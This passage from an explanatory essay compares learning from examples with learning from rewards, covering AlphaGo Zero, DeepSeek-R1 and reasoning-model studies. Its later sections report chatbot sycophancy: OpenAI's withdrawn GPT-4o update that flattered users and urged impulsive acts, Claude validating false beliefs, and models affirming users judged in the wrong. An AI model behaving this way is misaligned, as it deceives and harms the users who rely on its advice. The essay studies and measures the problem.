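Suppose a child initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy has a second function, and expects a knowledgeable teacher to demonstrate it 90% of the time if it exists. After a lesson on the squeaker alone, the chance falls to 9%. If the adult was called away or squeaked the toy by accident, she would have shown only one function whether or not the toy had a second, so the chance stays at 50%. If the child thinks there is a 50% chance that the teacher knows only about the squeaker, the chance of a second function falls to 35%.

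In a second experiment, 64 other preschoolers saw the squeaker demonstrated in one of four ways. Those who had a direct lesson found an average of 0.50 other functions, and those who watched the adult teach another child found 0.75. Children who watched her teach their own parent found 1.31, and children who watched her squeak the toy for her own amusement found 1.00. The researchers argue that a lesson for another child also shows what the watching child needs to know, while a lesson for an adult may leave out different things. They can't rule out that children paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although all the groups learned about the squeaker equally well.

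Exploration may narrow because of the demonstration rather than the teacher's involvement. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) found that signals of teaching didn't restrict preschoolers' later exploration if the children discovered how the toy worked for themselves. Bonawitz and colleagues had similarly suggested that teachers might wait until a child has had a chance to investigate.

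These experiments don't show that demonstrations affect machines in the same way. Standard fine-tuning raises the probability of the demonstrated words whether the teacher chose them deliberately, broke off early or produced them by accident, although these differences explain the children's behaviour. If a fine-tuned model explores less, it is probably because the other methods have become too rare to appear in its samples. A teacher could revive a child's curiosity by admitting that she doesn't know everything about the toy, but a model may need demonstrations of several methods.

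The experiments on insecure code showed that language models can respond to a teacher's purpose when the text states it, but nobody gave the children's test to a model. The children also played for only two or three minutes, while reward training can involve millions of attempts, which may be enough to undo an early bias.

### AlphaGo with and without human games

The best-known comparison in machines comes from the game of Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0.

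The human games weren't the only thing that had changed:

| | AlphaGo (2016 version) | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| First source of moves | Human games | Its own games, starting from random play |
| Description of the board | Stones, plus features that people designed | Stones only |
| Neural networks | One to choose moves, another to judge positions | One newer network for both |
| Judging a position | A network, plus quick simulated games | The network alone |

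The researchers trained several network designs on the same data to measure the effect of the new network. The newer type of network added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead is expected to win about 97% of games, so the improved design could account for much of the 100–0 result.

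In a better test, a network with the same new design as AlphaGo Zero learned from human games. It predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. The human-trained network learned only from a fixed collection of games, while AlphaGo Zero kept generating new and better ones. The test therefore shows that imitation alone falls behind self-play, but not whether a player that starts with imitation and continues with self-play ends up worse than one trained only by self-play.

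AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo, used nearly the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. This is the best evidence that human games held the system back, but Master also kept the human-designed features and quick simulated games, so human games were not the only difference between the two systems.

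AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard opening sequences that people use, and later favored some that were previously unknown. However, it was slow to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, and teaching it ladders would have saved time.

Go is also unusually well suited to learning without examples. The designers supplied the rules, and a program can determine the winner of every game. A player that faces a copy of itself wins about half the time at any level, so it always has an opponent of suitable difficulty, unlike a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

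### DeepSeek-R1 with and without examples

DeepSeek used similar reasoning to justify training R1-Zero without fine-tuning on worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* states the hypothesis that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". It adds that people often leave out the steps where they reflect on and check their work when they write solutions. DeepSeek therefore put no constraints on the content of R1-Zero's reasoning.

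On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. The final R1, which was trained on worked examples at two stages, scored 79.8%. AIME has 30 questions a year, so the difference is about half a question.

DeepSeek started again from R1-Zero's base model, this time with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It added them mainly to make the reasoning readable and keep it in one language, but also because R1-Zero's narrow training had left it weaker at tasks such as writing. Results from the intermediate versions show how the model changed during training.

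| Version | AIME 2024 | Chinese maths olympiad (CNMO 2024) | Graduate science questions (GPQA) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: rewards only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| First examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| Then rewards for reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Then a larger set of examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| R1: then a final round of rewards | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

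The model in the second row had been trained on a few thousand examples but had not yet had any reward training. Those examples raised its AIME score from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%, so the drop from 77.9% to 59.0% does not show that the examples did damage.

The third row is the fairer comparison with R1-Zero, because both models had trained on rewards for reasoning by that stage. The model that began with examples scored lower on all three tests of maths and science, and even the final R1 scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. This fits DeepSeek's hypothesis, but two other differences between the models could also explain it. The model that began with examples earned an extra reward for keeping to one language, which DeepSeek found slightly reduced performance. Its answers were also limited to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while R1-Zero's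 limit doubled late in training, after which its accuracy jumped.

R1-Zero's base model had also learned from human examples. DeepSeek says its training data included a great deal of mathematical and programming text, including worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment left out fine-tuning on chosen examples, whereas AlphaGo Zero was trained without any human games.

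### When initial examples help

A model needs some successes before rewards can improve it. In *Wan-R1* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a video generator to solve mazes by producing a clip of a ball moving from start to finish. The original generator never produced the exact shortest path in any of five kinds of maze, so a reward based only on exact matches would have had almost nothing to reinforce. This gave the researchers good reason to start reward training from a version already fine-tuned on demonstrations.

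| Exact shortest path | Original model | After demonstrations | After demonstrations and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 0% | 33.3% | 61.1% |
| Irregular maze | 0% | 56.9% | 47.9% |
| Maze with traps | 0% | 38.9% | 90.3% |
| 3D maze | 0% | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Sokoban | 0% | 4.2% | 30.6% |

A program tracked the ball and calculated the reward, which included partial credit for following the start of the correct path. Liu and colleagues say reward training improved results on every kind of maze, but their figures show a decline on irregular ones. The percentages suggest that each kind had about 72 test mazes, so the decline could be due to chance.

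Reward training hardly changed the share of clips in which the ball reached the goal. It was already 100% in two kinds of maze and stayed at about 70–75% in the other three. The model mainly learned to take the path the designers considered best. Like a demonstration, a reward can narrow exploration. Most of the reward here depended on matching that path step by step, so a different route to the goal would have earned little.

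### When the kind of example matters

Examples can also restrict later learning. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition maths problems using a tool that runs code. They wanted it to alternate between reasoning and calculation many times. Without initial examples, it drifted towards reasoning at length and barely used the tool. Rewarding the model only if it used the tool increased tool use for a while, but it often fell back to a trivial check at the end.

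The team then compared different sets of examples, all written by models rather than people. In two existing sets, most examples used the tool only once or twice. Models trained first on these sets did no better after reward training than the model trained without examples. A new set with many longer exchanges led to clearly better results.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers divided the new set by how often each example used the tool:

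| Initial examples | Number | Rank after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 uses of the tool | About 4,000 | 1 |
| All examples | About 45,000 | 2 |
| At most 5 uses | About 37,000 | 3 |
| At most 1 use | About 22,000 | 4 |

The model that began with the smallest set also had the highest entropy during reward training. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so this model was still producing a wider range of continuations. *ASTER* attributes the better result to the long exchanges, but the size of the set may also have contributed. If every set had the paper's standard six passes, the smallest one involved less than a fifth as many training steps as any other, and lighter fine-tuning should by itself preserve more of the model's variety.

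A model's score right after fine-tuning was a poor guide to how useful the fine-tuning examples were. On the 2025 AIME, the original model scored 72.7% without the tool. Fine-tuning on examples lowered this to 54.6%, but reward training then raised it to 85.0%. A developer who had tested the model only before reward training might have discarded the examples.

The team also varied how much the model could explore by allowing it either 10 or 50 uses of the tool per problem during reward training. When the test allowed up to 256 uses, the model trained with a limit of 50 scored 83.0% and the model trained with a limit of 10 scored 77.7%. When the test allowed only a few uses, the model trained with a limit of 10 did better. The right amount of exploration therefore depends partly on how people will use the finished model.

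### Does reward training add abilities?

The case for discovery assumes that a learner can find solutions it didn't already have. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether this happens in language models. They compared models before and after reward training on maths, coding and visual problems, with programs checking the answers. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, then:

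pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The measure can rank two models differently depending on k, as in this invented example:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that, in every family of models they tested, the reward-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts per problem reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem in one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version. As training went on, single-attempt accuracy rose while the number of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

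Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 hard grade-school problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The figure for the reward-trained model was 23 of 25. The researchers conclude that reward training mostly makes a model better at finding some solutions it could already produce, while making it worse at finding others.

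Fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve. This fits poorly with the simplest version of Silver and Sutton's argument, because the model learned new methods from examples, while training with rewards narrowed the range of methods it already had. Yue and colleagues don't consider this limit of reward training permanent, and suggest that better exploration, more training and longer interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

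Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. The researchers acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. Their limits of 128 to about 1,000 attempts are practical for maths problems with a checker. But a chatbot usually gives one answer to a question about ibuprofen, and the user couldn't pick out the one correct reply among 128. For that user, raising the success rate from 1% to 90% is as useful as adding a new ability.

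### Training at the edge of what a model can do

Later work suggests that the answer depends on the training problems. Nobody knows exactly what text large models were trained on, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small ones from scratch, with 100 million parameters each, for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. (This Yue is a different researcher.) A program generated arithmetic problems set in places such as zoos and schools, and varied the number of operations needed to solve them. The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reward training then used 200,000 samples from one of several difficulty ranges.

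On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training improved the model's accuracy on single attempts but not its pass@128, the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. This matched what Yue and colleagues had found. When the training problems needed 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points, both on those problems and on harder ones with up to 20 operations. Problems far beyond the model's ability were less useful for training. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses don't explain the gains.

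This is compatible with the result that reward training only reweights what the starting model can do, because a model can combine familiar steps into solutions that it would almost never have produced before. Suppose a model gets each part of a problem right 10% of the time. It solves two-part problems 1% of the time and four-part problems 0.01% of the time. Even 128 attempts at a four-part problem nearly always fail, so training on four-part problems from the start would hardly ever produce a reward. But if reward training on two-part problems raises the model's success on each part to 90%, it will solve four-part problems 66% of the time.

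The model does need to see the basics of a new setting before reward training can transfer its skills there. In another experiment, the researchers varied how many simple problems from a new setting the model saw before reward training. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the earlier data, reward training didn't transfer the model's skills. With 1%, it transferred them even to problems with 20 operations.

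These results reconcile the two sides for small models and artificial arithmetic, though large models may behave differently. Yue and colleagues tested mostly on standard maths and coding problems, which were probably common in the base models' earlier training data. The controlled study proposes an adaptive curriculum of problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

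The same study supports giving examples first. With total computing fixed, training partly on worked solutions near the edge of the model's ability and partly with rewards did 10.8 percentage points better on the hardest problems than training with rewards alone. However, each problem came with one approved chain of steps, and the marking program compared the model's reasoning with it. This kind of experiment can show that examples help a model reach a known solution, but not whether they stop it from finding a better one.

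## Evidence from chatbots in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose who gave the feedback and what the learner did with it. Companies also collect ratings of real conversations from their chatbots' users, but users often give these ratings before they know how the advice turned out. Someone who takes ibuprofen with lisinopril because a chatbot called the combination safe might leave a thumbs-up straight away and notice nothing wrong for weeks.

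### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. The next day, it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

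OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A follow-up on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed the use of memory. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

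Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how this can happen, suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on users' ratings, and the model starts out giving each answer half the time. The last column uses the earlier formula for reward training, with λ = 5.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on users' ratings | Agreeable answer's lead | Agreeable answers after training |
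|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −0.4 | 12% |
| 70% | 30% | −0.1 | 38% |
| 60% | 40% | +0.2 | 73% |

If two separate changes each move 10 points of weight to users' ratings, the agreeable answer still scores lower than the alternative after either change alone, but it scores higher after both, and training then favours it.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had mixed results. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users given the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called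 this the wrong decision.

This diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and the company hedges it with phrases such as "early assessment" and "may have played a part". Outsiders could observe the behaviour, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes, but they couldn't inspect the training. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the weight of the new reward or compares the update with a version trained without it. It is also unclear when OpenAI began training on thumbs ratings. In a comment collected in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe took this to be the first time the company had added such a reward, and called any use of thumbs-up data risky, but OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

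OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and to invite some users to try new versions early. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### What users of Claude rate highly

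Evidence from a second company also suggests that users sometimes approve of replies that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

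Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In moderate and severe cases, this most often happened when Claude sycophantically validated what the user already believed. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", but a thumbs-up left when the draft appeared would not reflect that regret.

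Claude models did the classifying. Their severity ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

The thumbs-up result also comes from comparing different conversations, not different replies to the same person. Disempowerment potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. People may rate personal conversations more generously whatever the reply, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody preferred the riskier replies. To rule this out, researchers would need to assign the replies at random.

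### Affirmation by eleven models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) did this in three experiments. The researchers first used three sets of prompts to measure how often 11 models affirmed something a user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | How often people affirmed the action | How often the models did |
|---|---|---|
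| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 48% more than people |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature | Not reported | 47% |

The study's headline result is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, because a percentage increase can't be calculated from a baseline of 0%, and 49 is close to the average of the three figures in the last column. If so, the models affirmed about 87% of the actions in the requests for advice.

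According to the study's 2025 preprint, which has the same title, the models had to judge the author of each Reddit post as either in the wrong or not in the wrong. A model that guessed at random would therefore have affirmed 50% of the authors. To distinguish a bias towards the user from poor judgement, the researchers would also need posts whose authors were in the right.

For the other two sets, GPT-4o labelled the replies, and the main figures count only those that clearly affirmed or clearly rejected the action. This left a median of 885 replies per model to the requests for advice and 1,432 to the harmful statements, less than a third of each set. The preprint reports that models still affirmed the action far more often than people did when the researchers counted the remaining replies in various ways.

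### Experiments with 2,405 people

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma posted on Reddit, where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

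The table shows the effect of affirmation in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, first experiment | Imagined dilemma, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

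People who read affirming replies were also less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dilemma (50% did so, against 75%). A warmer style did not significantly change people's judgements. People rated a reply more highly when told that a person had written it, but affirmation affected their judgements about as much either way.

The main limitation is that the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from affirmation making them surer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

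In the third experiment nobody knows who was at fault, so a participant who became more certain may have been right to do so. The experiments also measured what people intended to do about the conflict, not what they did, and all the participants lived in the United States.

Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the "preference" for affirmation is a difference between two groups' ratings. This is good evidence about thumbs ratings, which users also give to one reply at a time. It is weaker evidence about preference labels, since people may notice different things when they see two answers side by side.

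### A loop between users and training

The study suggests a feedback loop: when a chatbot takes someone's side in a quarrel, they become surer that they were right, rate the reply highly and return for more advice. If the company trains its next model on such ratings, that model will take users' sides more often, especially as strong optimisation can amplify a small reward advantage for doing so.

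The experiments support the steps up to the rating. Cheng and colleagues infer the later steps, writing that optimisation for immediate satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. They did not trace the training of any of the 11 models, so their study can't show that users' ratings made those models sycophantic. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is more direct evidence for the training step, but it covers only one update and relies on the company's own reporting.

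OpenAI's account also shows that feedback can affect which model is released, even when it isn't used as a reward in training. Users' reactions in the A/B test helped persuade the company to release the update. A developer who removed thumbs ratings from training but still chose between finished models by their popularity would continue to favor models that agree with users.

Replacing users' ratings with a reward model may not be enough either. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential.

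### Whether sycophancy has fallen since

The *Science* study tested its models between March and August 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations of models. Anthropic's more recent *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, and it was twice as high when users pushed back as when they didn't.

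Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways users push back. Claude gave two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. This training used AI feedback rather than users' approval. Anthropic used real conversations collected through the thumbs button to test the new models.

In those tests, the new model continued conversations in which an earlier version of Claude had already been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. This is an encouraging result on a hard test, but Anthropic's choice of conversations may favour new models. If a collection contains only conversations where older models failed, a new model can look better just because it fails in different conversations.

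Anthropic also reports progress in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on how it tested the model. Anthropic calls sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Developers need to measure both problems, because a model could get a perfect score for avoiding sycophancy by discouraging everyone.

These results suggest that sycophancy in Claude has fallen but not disappeared. Anthropic measured its own products and used its own models as graders, so the results are limited evidence about other chatbots. In the independent tests described earlier, Yao and colleagues found sycophancy in open models too. The 9% and 49% figures can't show a trend because they are based on different definitions of sycophancy and different conversations.

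### Changes that happen together

Changes in a company's own figures over time are also hard to interpret. Among conversations that Claude's users left feedback on, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic had just released. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more.

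The average sycophancy rate can change because people ask about different things. In Anthropic's 2026 sample, 12% of requests for guidance were about relationships. The sycophancy rate was 25% for those requests and 9% overall, which implies a rate of about 7% for the rest. If relationships grew to 30% of requests, the overall rate would rise to about 12% without any change to the model.

However, the rest of the model seldom stays the same when the feedback changes. OpenAI's update combined new rewards with changes to memory and data, and the company changed the system prompt before restoring the old version. It says the new prompt reduced much of the harm, so instructions alone can noticeably change how sycophantic a chatbot is. Someone who saw only ChatGPT's replies that week couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from the thumbs ratings. Anthropic likewise says it can't attribute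 the improvement in Opus 4.7 to the new training examples, because so much else changes between models.

To isolate the effect of users' ratings, a company would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether those ratings count towards the reward, and assign users to them at random. It would also need to ask the users weeks later how the advice had worked out, because a thumbs-up given on the day may not show whether the advice was good.
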